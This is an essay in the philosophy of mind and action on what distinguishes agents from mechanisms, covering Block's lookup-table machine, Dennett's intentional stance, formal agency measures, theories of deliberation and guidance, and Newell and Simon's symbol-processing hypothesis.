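Block replies that his machine need only be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. A definition of "even number" that fails for a single number is wrong, even if that number is too long for anyone to write down. Likewise, if an unintelligent thing could have the capacity to behave sensibly, then intelligence isn't that capacity, even if no universe like ours has room for the thing.

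Some defenders of the Turing test claim only that whatever passes it in the actual world thinks. McDermott cites Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who hold that Turing meant this and was not defining thought. An exhaustive table of replies would be too large to exist, so it is no counterexample. If a computer that fits in a room talks sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose, it must be working out its replies from something far smaller than such a table. So behaviour can be good evidence about mechanism even if agency depends on more than behaviour.

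Block thinks the gap between a table and a real program might be narrower than one would expect from the numbers. People in long conversations get bored, misread things and ramble, so a machine might do as well as most people with a modest set of stored conversations and some tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning stock questions.

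McDermott rejects this. Suppose a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A program that stores the name and retrieves it when asked needs only one branch, but it is no longer just a table. McDermott argues that to save enough space, programmers would need to solve hard problems about how language and knowledge work, and nobody could then call the result a trick. Some definitions of intelligence include this demand for compactness by limiting the length of the program. Language models are also too compact to be tables in Block's sense, so critics who liken them to lookup tables can't mean that kind of table.

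### Whose intelligence is it?

Block credits the programmers for everything the table does, but he doesn't rule out intelligent machines. If programmers built a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, he would count its intelligence as its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child. If the table makes a clever pun, however, some programmer already thought of that pun for that exact conversation. The table relays the programmers' intelligence as a two-way radio relays a speaker's, except that the programmers wrote all their replies before the conversation began.

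In a footnote to his paper, Block attributes the table's lack of intelligence to its elementary processing rather than its history. He says the same table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as elementary.

Block also considers whether this is mere prejudice against unfamiliar mechanisms. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds process information quite differently from ours. He agrees that it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent, but his conclusion rules out only one sort of mechanism. The table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which may have to do with applying general principles, though Block admits he can't say much more about what it is.

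Block defends this vagueness by arguing that if a definition of life counted paper clips as alive, we could reject it without having a better one. That is fair up to a point, but everyone agrees that paper clips aren't alive, while some philosophers think the table would have a mind. Without an account of richness, Block can give them little reason to change their minds.

McDermott, one of the sceptics, asks where the table could have come from. If an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha answers the judge live, the judge is talking to the actor. Suppose instead that many actors each record an answer to one possible remark, and the judge hears the answer that fits. The judge is still talking to people, after a short delay. McDermott extends the recordings to cover two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually the whole conversation, and sees no point at which the judge stops talking to actors.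 He therefore disqualifies tables made this way.

McDermott assumes that a computer program could model Aunt Bertha's mind. Compilers, which translate programs into faster forms, often "unroll" loops, replacing an instruction to do something three times with three copies of it. If a compiler fully unrolled an hour of the model's reading and replying, it would produce a gigantic set of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. The program's abilities would not change at any stage. McDermott concludes that if the original program has beliefs and intelligence, the table has them too.

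This argument has two problems. First, a man can go bald one hair at a time, so the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't show that nothing has been lost. Second, the compiler can't replace the instruction "work out a reply to this remark" with the reply itself until it has worked out the reply, which seems to mean running the model on every possible conversation. If the model thinks, the thinking happened during compilation, and the finished table looks like a recording of that thinking, much as it would be a recording of the actors.

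McDermott is more convincing when he says that a diagram of every possible conversation doesn't reveal a mechanism. A machine needs about 61,000 bits, or less than 8 kilobytes, to keep its place in a tree with 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ branching points. An ordinary program with that much memory could move through it by calculating each step. The tree describes a policy, and a system is a lookup table only if it follows the policy by retrieving stored answers.

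### Could the table be an agent after all?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If so, the example supports a form of behaviourism. Ben-Yami cites Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

The objection is most plausible for a machine that only types. People also use words to ask for things they then pick up, give directions they then follow, and make promises they keep or break. Block's first machine does none of this, but his robot would do it all. Anyone making the same objection to the robot would have to find a fault in behaviour that the programmers had matched to a person's in every situation.

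In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar goes further and holds that the table has beliefs, desires and intelligence. In his version, surgeons replace your brain with a computer full of spreadsheets. Each sheet lists the possible states of your senses, the movement to make in response to each, and the number of the sheet to open next. Your body goes on behaving exactly as it would have.

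Pelczar's main argument is that our beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour that we take as a sign of belief. He says that the way the brain's outputs depend on its inputs is primarily responsible. The spreadsheets' outputs depend on their inputs in the same way, so he concludes that they have the same beliefs. Opponents can reply that this dependence itself needs explaining, and that the brain's internal wiring explains it. Pelczar grants that his argument fails if they can show that something in the wiring is necessary for thought, and he goes through the candidates.

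One candidate is flexibility. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, two philosophers who side with Block, complain that the table is static, since everything in it was there from the start. Pelczar answers that its later responses do depend on its earlier states, because these determine which sheet is open. He then imagines a demon who wrote down every possible state of your brain before you were born. He says this wouldn't stop you thinking, even if the demon used the notebook to move your brain from each state to the next. Many people would accept the first claim but hesitate at the second, because the notebook would then determine each new state in place of the brain, which is exactly what Block objects to.

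Another candidate is efficiency. Pelczar points out that cold-blooded animals use less energy than warm-blooded ones to keep a workable body temperature, yet nobody concludes that warm-blooded animals don't regulate theirs. Likewise, an inefficient process may still be thinking. If he is right about all this, premise 8 is false for beliefs and desires, and a table could be an agent even on the standard theory, though it still wouldn't plan.

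### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett offers the most influential alternative to Block's view. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how we know, without looking inside an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires.

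We use the intentional stance on each other, and it also works on many other things. For example, we can predict that a chess program will leave a knight alone because it "knows" that taking the knight would lose it a rook. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can predict this way, reliably and extensively, really has beliefs and desires. On this view, a robot run by a lookup table is as much an agent as the person whose behaviour it matches.

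Dennett calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although one that we can detect only by trying the intentional stance and seeing whether it works. We could also try to predict people from their birth dates, but that strategy fails, so there are no "astrological systems". People still often take the intentional stance to mean that beliefs are just a convenient fiction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes the stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system is really like.

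He also argues that someone who never used the intentional stance would miss something real. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, a Martian tracks the physical path of everything involved in a human affair, while an Earthling predicts the outcome from what the people believe and want. The Martian knows all the physics but would find the Earthling's success miraculous. The Earthling uses a pattern that persists through countless small physical disturbances, and we can describe it only in terms of beliefs and desires.

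This view explains how we can know that other people have beliefs without opening their heads, and it allows Block's Martians to be agents, whatever is inside their heads. It also lets us check for agency. But it seems to count too many things as agents. Dennett himself says that the stance works on thermostats, clams, and even lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground.

It isn't clear that Dennett wanted to include the lookup table. Block reports that in 1978 Dennett responded to an early version of his paper by proposing an extra condition, that the system must produce its sensible replies without an explosive growth in the amount of searching. Block replied that adding this condition concedes his point, since how a system searches is a fact about its internal processing. He also objected that human brains might fail the condition if it requires avoiding explosive growth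 altogether, while some version of the table might pass if it only requires postponing that growth for long enough.

Another worry is that predicting a system is not the same as explaining it. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) stresses this and looks for agency in how a system starts its own actions. Even prediction may require some attention to mechanism. In the Alignment Forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, one contributor suggests that an intentional description should also have to predict behaviour in new kinds of situation. To find one that does, we would look for a description that mirrors the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible. This is good advice for studying real systems, where we see only a sample of what they might do, but it doesn't separate the table from the person, because they behave alike in new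 situations too.

### Agents and devices

A falling stone can be said to want to reach the ground, but this doesn't help us predict its curved path, and Newton's laws do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device*, in their terms, is something that we describe directly by how it responds to inputs. An *agent* is something that we describe by a goal, from which we then work out its responses. Given a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y*, the probability that it is an agent is

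P(agent | *x*, *y*) = *G*(*y* | *x*) / (*G*(*y* | *x*) + *D*(*y* | *x*)).

Here *D* is the probability of those outputs averaged over all the devices under consideration, and *G* is their probability averaged over all the agents. The formula is Bayes' rule starting from even odds. An agent takes one of the best actions for its goal most of the time but makes mistakes at some rate, and the calculation averages over possible rates.

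Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its move based on its last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ rules. An agent had one of only four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The scores below are negative logarithms of *D* and *G*, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | Score as a device | Score as an agent | Better explanation |
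|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 percent) |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means that the path was about 940 times as probable under the agent explanation, so the probability that the triangle was an agent was about 99.9 percent. The triangle that turned at walls behaved much like the toy in the hedge maze. A simple rule predicts its behavior better than the possible explanation that it wanted to avoid walls.

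The method also gives sensible results for harder cases. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that can play well without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. So a system that only reacts can still count as an agent. A lookup table would get the same probability as the person it matches, because the formula uses only inputs and outputs.

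Whether a system is classed as an agent also depends on the observer. In one trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. When the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, the agent explanation scored 92.1, far worse than the device explanation's 64.5 (lower is better). Once the observer allowed for occasional changes, the agent score improved to 30.3, and the same path became strong evidence of agency. An observer with unlimited computing power could also consider devices that contain a complete planning program. These can imitate any agent with only a fixed penalty for describing the program, so the device explanation could never lose by more than that penalty. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective, in that it includes the observer's background knowledge and biases.

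### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They start from four properties that an agent must have, adapted from Barandiaran's definition, and argue that we have to make such a choice before we can tell whether a system has each one.

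The first property is individuality, meaning a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. The second property is that an agent must be the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball does not start its own fall. Researchers have a formal method for finding agents in a causal model, but its result can depend on which variables they include.

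An agent must also have goals, but almost anything can be said to have them. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, any behaviour is optimal for a goal that values every outcome equally. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The last property is adaptivity, which means that inputs affect what the agent does. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

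A *reference frame* is a set of choices on all four points. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that agency is frame-dependent. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power might be a guide.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so no longer an objective feature of anything. As it stands, that conclusion doesn't follow, because a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the track, and anyone can check both speeds.

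Physicists can convert a speed in one frame into the speed in another, and they agree on which quantities stay the same in all frames. The theory of Abel and colleagues has no rule for converting between frames of agency, and nobody else has one either. If the choice of frame were completely arbitrary, we could make a rock an agent by choosing a frame that suited it, and the objection would succeed. But Abel and colleagues have shown only that reasonable people could disagree about a thermostat, not that all frames are equally good. Every reasonable frame may still make the woman with the map an agent and the rock not one.

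The alternative that Kagan and colleagues offer also depends on the choice of frame. They sort systems into three classes: those that only react, those that have memory but follow fixed rules, and those whose rules change as a result of their own activity. Only the third class can contain agents. Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees, what it does depends on whether the heating is already on. If we count the switch as part of the thermostat, the thermostat has a memory, but if we don't, the switch's position is just another input and the thermostat only reacts. The lookup table is similarly ambiguous. We can describe it as one fixed rule applied to the whole history or, as in Pelczar's spreadsheets, as a new rule at every step.

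Frames also don't settle the disagreement between Block and Dennett. If a frame includes only inputs and outputs, the person and the table that matches her always get the same verdict. If it may also include the steps in between, she can count as an agent even though the table does not. Abel and colleagues mostly discuss agency as a feature of input-output systems, but the causal variables in their frames could equally describe the steps inside.

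## Is deliberation what sets an agent's problem solving apart?

If agency depends on the steps between input and output, a definition of agency has to specify which steps. The oldest candidate is *deliberation*, which means representing several options, comparing them, and choosing one because of the comparison. The map reader in the hedge maze deliberated when she traced the corridors and took the shortest, while the toy followed the hedge without comparing routes.

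The words "because of" matter. A man who has already decided to buy a red car may draw up a table of rival cars to show his wife, and the red one may come out on top. He has compared options, but the comparison didn't lead to the purchase.

### From Aristotle to Bratman

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, held that people deliberate only about things in their own power. No Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, and nobody deliberates about the solstices. He also held that people take the end for granted and deliberate about the means. A doctor asks what would produce health, then what would produce that, and works backwards until she reaches something she can do at once, which is where she starts acting. If a cold bath would bring down the fever, and the bath needs water from the well, she starts by sending someone to the well.

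Aristotle called the result of deliberation *choice*, and he thought that children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, as does an adult who acts on the spur of the moment. Purpose doesn't require deliberation either. In *Physics*, he observed that spiders and ants make things without inquiry, and added that even craft "does not deliberate".

In the best-known comparison between people and animals on this point, Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* that a bee builds better cells than many architects could, but that even the worst architect imagines the building before he builds it. An architect who knew only one design, and compared it with nothing, would pass this test but not Aristotle's. Marx also expected the worker to keep his attention on the purpose throughout the job, which a driver with her mind on something else does not do.

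The philosopher of action Michael Bratman is more interested in what happens after the choice. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) start from the fact that deliberation takes time. The longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions behind it. No real agent can work out the best available action at every instant, so it has to settle some questions early and leave them settled. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman describes how partial plans do this. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to drive to her sister's on Friday. Her plan gives her a further problem to solve, because the car needs a new tyre. It also rules out dinner with friends on Friday and guides what she does on the day. She acts on her decision for the rest of the week without deliberating again about whether to go.

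*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises this picture from the standpoint of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, compares the outcomes with its predictions, and adjusts. The paper disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation, comes before planning, and switches an agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The switch could fail if, for example, the tyre turns out to cost £300 and the woman begins to wonder whether the visit is worth it. Bratman can reply that she would never make the journey if she wondered this every time she thought about it.

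### Reflection, comparison and competing goals

"Deliberation" usually suggests conscious reflection, as when someone wonders whether to take a job. The word can also cover any internal comparison of represented options, conscious or not. In this broader sense, a chess program that searches through possible moves would deliberate on every turn.

A definition from AI safety research breaks deliberation into three parts. The system *proposes* candidates, *promotes* or demotes them by some criterion, and *acts* on the result. If there is only ever one candidate, the process is a *reaction*.

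A woman driving home from a new job for the first time might deliberate about her route. She proposes three options: the motorway, the coast road and the streets through town. She estimates that they would take 25, 35 and 30 minutes, ranks them by time, and acts by taking the motorway. On the way, a lorry stops suddenly and she hits the brake. This is a reaction, because she didn't consider both braking and not braking and score each option.

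Each part can go wrong separately. If she has never heard of a back road that takes 20 minutes, she won't find it by comparing the other three routes more carefully. Conversely, good proposals can make comparison unnecessary. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, calculates which small change to the network would reduce its errors fastest, and makes that change. Each step has only one candidate, so it is a reaction. Natural selection tries enormous numbers of variants, yet under the right conditions gradient descent gets comparable results with far fewer resources.

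By this definition, natural selection deliberates, with mutations as the proposals and survival as the promotion. So does an ant colony, whose foragers try many paths and lay scent along the good ones. The slime mould in its maze would qualify too. The definition is too broad if deliberation is meant to distinguish agents from everything else. The obvious fix is to require that the candidates be representations. This would exclude natural selection and the slime mould, because a mutant moth is an actual moth rather than a representation of one, and the mould's candidate routes are parts of its body.

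In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, the philosopher of biology Hugh Desmond instead describes deliberation as weighing several goals at once. His model is a judge sentencing someone whom a jury has found guilty. She has no fixed outcome in mind, weighs everything relevant to the case, and decides. A judge who took 25 percent off the sentence for three mitigating factors and 30 percent for four would only be calculating, because whoever wrote the formula had already done the deliberating. Desmond says the same of anyone who simply maximises a given utility function.

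Desmond insists on several goals because he thinks that pursuing one goal, however flexibly, doesn't show agency. Natural selection may have "pre-decided" what an animal does in each type of situation. But a grazing gazelle that sees a lion approaching has two inherited goals, eating and staying alive, and at some distance neither clearly outweighs the other. If natural selection hasn't determined what the gazelle does in that exact situation, the gazelle has to decide for itself. He thinks this weighing need not be mental. The mechanisms for feeding and fleeing are each active to some degree, and the more active one determines what the gazelle does.

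Even a bacterium might deliberate. *E. coli* has receptors that *The Baffling Intelligence of a Single Cell* compares to noses, and it steers by what they detect, a behaviour called chemotaxis. The receptor Tar draws the cell towards the amino acid aspartate and away from metal ions, while Tsr draws it towards serine and away from leucine. When the signals conflict, the bacteria sometimes pause. Desmond takes this as a sign of balanced goals, but he leaves open whether the bacteria deliberate, because natural selection may have fixed how they break the tie. To find out, biologists would have to control the surroundings of individual cells to within micrometres and learn what makes each cell go one way or the other.

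A rock balanced on a precipice also breaks a tie when the wind tips it over. Desmond answers that Newton's laws had already determined the rock's fall. But physical laws presumably govern the gazelle as well, so he has to add that for organisms the rival explanation is natural selection, not physics. He accepts that agency then depends on which explanations are being compared, and says that "is this particular organism an agent?" is not a well-formed question. A bigger problem is that two bacteria may break the same tie differently because their receptors happened to cluster differently as they grew. Natural selection didn't determine this difference, but it doesn't follow that the bacteria deliberated.

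### Why not everything can begin with deliberation

In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first considering what to do and then doing it. Considering is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly. If doing it intelligently required some earlier considering, nobody could ever start. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed the argument in 2012:

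1. Suppose that nobody can act for a reason without deliberating first.
2. Deliberating is itself something that people do for reasons. For example, a woman turns her mind to a job offer because she must answer by tomorrow.
3. So she must have deliberated about whether to deliberate, and before that about whether to do *that*, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations before acting.
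5. People do act for reasons, so the supposition is false.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that processes that aren't voluntary must be able to produce action for a reason. Aristotle similarly wrote that people tell by perception whether something is bread, and that if they were always deliberating they would "have to go on to infinity".

The regress argument seems decisive against the claim that every action needs conscious deliberation. It doesn't refute the claim that every action needs an internal comparison, because a comparison may happen without anyone deciding to make it. A chess program, for example, starts searching when its opponent moves, without first deciding to search, so there is no regress. But if the comparison merely happens inside a person, like digestion, it is less clear why acting on it makes the action hers, which is a problem for anyone who wants deliberation to explain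 agency.

### Decisions on the fire ground

The regress shows that some actions begin without conscious deliberation, but not how many. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They found 156 points at which an officer could have done something else, and classified how the officer had settled on a course of action.

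| How the officer settled on an action | All incidents | Without the pumping station fire |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation, or recalled a similar incident | 127 | 117 |
| Compared options | 18 | 10 |
| Devised something new | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 156 | 134 |

Officers compared options at just under 12 percent of the decision points, or about 7 percent if we exclude an unusual fire at an oil pumping station. That fire took almost a week to contain, was outside the local firefighters' experience, and led to many group decisions.

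One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back of the house. The water had less effect than he expected. He noticed that the house was very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together in ways he knew well.

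The interviewers looked for comparisons first and tried other descriptions only when they found none, so they probably didn't miss many that the officers could remember. But some of the events the officers were recalling were more than five years old, and nobody formally checked whether different researchers would classify the same decision the same way. The researchers also counted a decision point if any alternative existed, even one the interviewer had to suggest, which lowers the share of deliberated decisions. The most important limitation is that officers couldn't report comparisons they weren't aware of making, just as a neural network's moves alone don't show whether it looks ahead. The study is therefore strong evidence that experts often act without conscious deliberation, but much weaker evidence that they act without comparing anything.

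Klein's later book, *Sources of Power*, describes how fire commanders often imagine carrying out an action before they order it. If they foresee that it would fail, they think of another, and they take the first they expect to work without looking for the best. A commander who does this uses a model of the fire but never compares two options, so he doesn't deliberate under the definition, although by any ordinary standard he is thinking. The definition could be broadened to include him by counting "don't do it" as a rival option. It would still exclude a thermostat, which has two options, on and off, but never predicts what either would do.

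### Being ready to intervene

Everyday habits raise the same difficulty. According to Felletti, habits are dispositions that build up through repetition, and familiar situations then trigger them without a desire or intention having to cause the action. A driver who goes home with her mind on something else doesn't compare options at the last junction, but turning into her own street is still something she does, in a way that shivering is not.

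The driver has the *capacity* to deliberate throughout, and a defender of deliberation could say that this is all an agent needs. But she also has it while she sneezes, and a sneeze isn't an action, so the capacity has to be connected in some way with what she is doing.

Harry Frankfurt proposed such a connection in 1978. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, describes Frankfurt's example of a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. The car still moves under his *guidance*, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so. Guidance therefore requires neither deliberation nor an actual correction. Simple animals are capable of it too. Frankfurt suggested that a spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when a boy moves them with strings.

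Di Nucci thinks that guidance should replace mental causes in the definition of action. Davidson's unnerved climber has the right mental states but no control over his hand, whereas the absent-minded driver has control because she would brake if a child ran into the road. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that existing versions of the guidance theory have problems, and proposes starting instead from Frankfurt's further claim that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

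Self-correction alone isn't enough for guidance. The pupil of an eye adjusts to the light, but, as Carter explains, Frankfurt doesn't count its widening as an action, because the person doesn't guide it. This test works for people because we already agree that there is a person who might be controlling the movement. It doesn't help with a thermostat, which corrects the temperature, because we would have to know whether the thermostat is an agent before we could tell whether it guides the temperature or merely contains a mechanism that does.

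### Stored decisions

In programming, *caching* means storing the result of a calculation so that the program needn't repeat it. People do this with decisions. The woman with the new job compares three routes on her first evening. After a few weeks, she takes the motorway exit as soon as she sees the roundabout. If the comparison takes two minutes, making it once instead of on each of 200 evenings saves her 398 minutes. Chai and Railton note more generally that wired-in behaviour requires less thought and may serve an agent well in recurring circumstances, but leaves it less flexible when circumstances change.

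One driver compares the routes home each evening, and another follows her habit. Normally both take the motorway, so their routes don't distinguish them. Then roadworks add 20 minutes to the motorway drive, which now takes 45. If the driver who compares routes has heard about the roadworks, she goes through town in 30 minutes. The driver with the habit loses 15 minutes every evening until something makes her reconsider. If she moves house, she may even drive to her old address by mistake.

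A good cache therefore needs a way to detect when a question should be reopened. Bratman and colleagues designed one for planning programs. By default, the program filters out options that conflict with its current plan, but an override lets through those that seem important enough to reconsider. If the override is too sensitive, the program saves hardly any time. If it isn't sensitive enough, the program keeps following a bad plan, such as a route through the roadworks, for months.

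A habit seems to count as action even if the person didn't deliberate when she formed it. Caching suggests defending the deliberation account by saying that earlier deliberation is what makes a habit an action. The driver would then be acting, since she once compared the routes herself, but the thermostat and the lookup table would not, since engineers and programmers did the comparing for them. But suppose another driver followed a colleague's car on her first evening and has never considered any other route. Years later, both women drive home the same way, equally ready to brake or turn back, so it would be very odd to say that only one of them is acting.

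### The six cases

The verdicts differ a great deal with the meaning of "deliberation", and guidance gives different ones again.

| | Conscious reflection | Comparing represented options | Weighing several goals | Ready to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No | No | No clear goal to protect |
| Slime mould | No | Probably not | Possibly, when food lies in bright light | Partly, as it can reroute |
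| Lookup table | No | No | No, the programmers settled every response | Behaves as if it were |
| Driver acting from habit | No | Apparently not | Only if goals conflict on the way | Yes |
| Chess program that searches | No | Yes | No, it maximises one score | Within the game |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Corrects itself, but so does a pupil |

Defining deliberation as conscious reflection doesn't include anything it shouldn't, but it excludes the driver and most of what the fire officers did. Defining it as a comparison of represented options also seems to exclude the driver, and it includes the chess program. Some people would call including the program a mistake, but their reason would have to be something other than a lack of deliberation.

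Desmond's test might include the slime mould, but its worse fault is that it excludes the map reader in the maze. She has one goal, to get out, and ranks the routes by length, so by Desmond's standard she is calculating, like the judge with the formula. Yet few examples of an agent solving a problem are clearer. Guidance gives the right answer about the driver, but it does not easily exclude a robot run by a lookup table, which would brake, swerve and turn back exactly when the driver would.

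A weaker claim avoids most of these difficulties. An agent need not deliberate before it acts, but when things go wrong it must be able to reconsider what to do and compare the alternatives. The driver can do this as soon as she sees the roadworks, but the thermostat never can. The robot with the table would slow down, appear to think, and set off through town without comparing the two roads. The chess program reconsiders what to play at every move, but not whether to play chess.

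## Is symbol processing what sets it apart?

The chess program chooses a move by building descriptions of positions that aren't on the board and changing them one move at a time. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon argued that everything intelligent works in roughly this way. Their *physical symbol system hypothesis* is that machines which process symbols have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

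A *symbol system* is a machine that builds and transforms expressions, some of which stand for things outside it. Symbols are physical patterns, such as ink marks or voltages in a memory, and an expression is an arrangement of them. "Knight on f3" is an expression, and a program can copy it, change f3 to e5, or delete it. Newell and Simon say an expression stands for an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process that the system can carry out, as a line of a program does.

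By "necessary", Newell and Simon mean that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. By "sufficient", they mean that people could organise any large enough symbol system to have general intelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if it has the same scope as human action, meaning that in any real situation it can act in ways that suit its ends and adapt to its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They compare the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and stress that it could be false. The hypothesis is about intelligence rather than agency, but symbol processing is also a natural candidate for what the map reader has that the toy in the hedge maze lacks.

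### Problem spaces

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is. Newell and Simon answer that a solver needs only a way to produce possible solutions and a way to test whether one is correct. The solver works in a *problem space*, made up of a start state, a set of *operators* that turn one state into another, and a test for the goal.

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, three discs of different sizes sit on peg A, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move them all to peg C, one at a time, using peg B as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the discs on a peg can be in only one order, so the problem space has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states.

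*Means-ends analysis* is one way to search such a space. The solver finds an important difference between the current state and the goal, looks up an operator that reduces that kind of difference, and applies it. If something prevents this, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal. For the tower, it goes as follows:

1. The large disc is on A and should be on C, so the operator to apply is "move the large disc to C".
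2. The other two discs are in the way. Getting both of them onto B becomes a subgoal.
3. The medium disc can't move to B until the small one is out of the way. So the small disc goes to C, the medium disc goes to B, and the small disc goes on top of it.
4. The large disc goes to C.
5. The medium disc should also be on C, but the small one is on top of it. So the small disc goes to A, the medium disc goes to C, and the small disc follows.

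That makes seven moves, and no solution is shorter. The large disc must move at least once, and the other two must be on the spare peg before it can. Getting them there takes at least three moves, and putting them back on top takes at least three more. A solver that picked legal moves at random would need about 142 on average.

Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw built means-ends analysis into a program called the General Problem Solver. Ohlsson (2012) points out in *The Problems with Problem Solving* that the program was less general than its name suggests, because someone had to write a new table of differences and operators for each type of task. The table matters even for three discs. If it ranked the small disc's position as the most important difference, the program would first stack the two smaller discs on C, where they would block the large one.

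### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon used the think-aloud method of their DONALD + GERALD study to find out whether people search problem spaces too. Their 1972 book on human problem solving also applies the method to chess and to a task that resembles logic. As Ohlsson describes the method, the researcher traces the person's path through the problem space, looks for rules that would have picked the same actions, and runs those rules as a program to see whether it follows the same path.

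In *Human Problem Solving*, an article based on the last chapter of the book of the same name, Simon and Newell report that people all seemed to search one step at a time, and that they used rules of thumb to keep the search small. Laboratory experiments also found that people can hold about seven symbols in short-term memory and need five or ten seconds to store a new one in long-term memory.

The method had trouble producing anything more general, because people solved the same problem in different ways. When Ohlsson gave people clues about the order of some coloured blocks, some pictured the whole stack and others eliminated wrong answers one by one. There is no obvious way to average these strategies. Means-ends analysis was not universal either. In one well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber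 the missionaries. People who solved it made short runs of forward moves, without the nested subgoals that the General Problem Solver would have used.

Transcripts also have gaps. According to *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), people who think aloud put into words what they are attending to in short-term memory. A comparison made outside attention would be missing from the transcript, just as the fire officers couldn't report comparisons they weren't aware of making.

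Simon and Newell state the most serious limitation themselves. The better a system adapts to a task, the more its behaviour reflects the task rather than the system. The three-disc tower has only one seven-move solution, so everyone who finds it makes the same moves, whatever goes on inside them. They write that, apart from a few limits on speed and memory, the system behind human thinking "might be almost anything". The transcripts are good evidence that people search when they face an unfamiliar puzzle, but weak evidence that only a symbol system could do what people do.

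### How a program plays chess

A chess program starts from the current position and generates every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position, mostly by counting pieces, with a pawn commonly worth 1 point, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Working backwards, the program assumes its opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for it, and it plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

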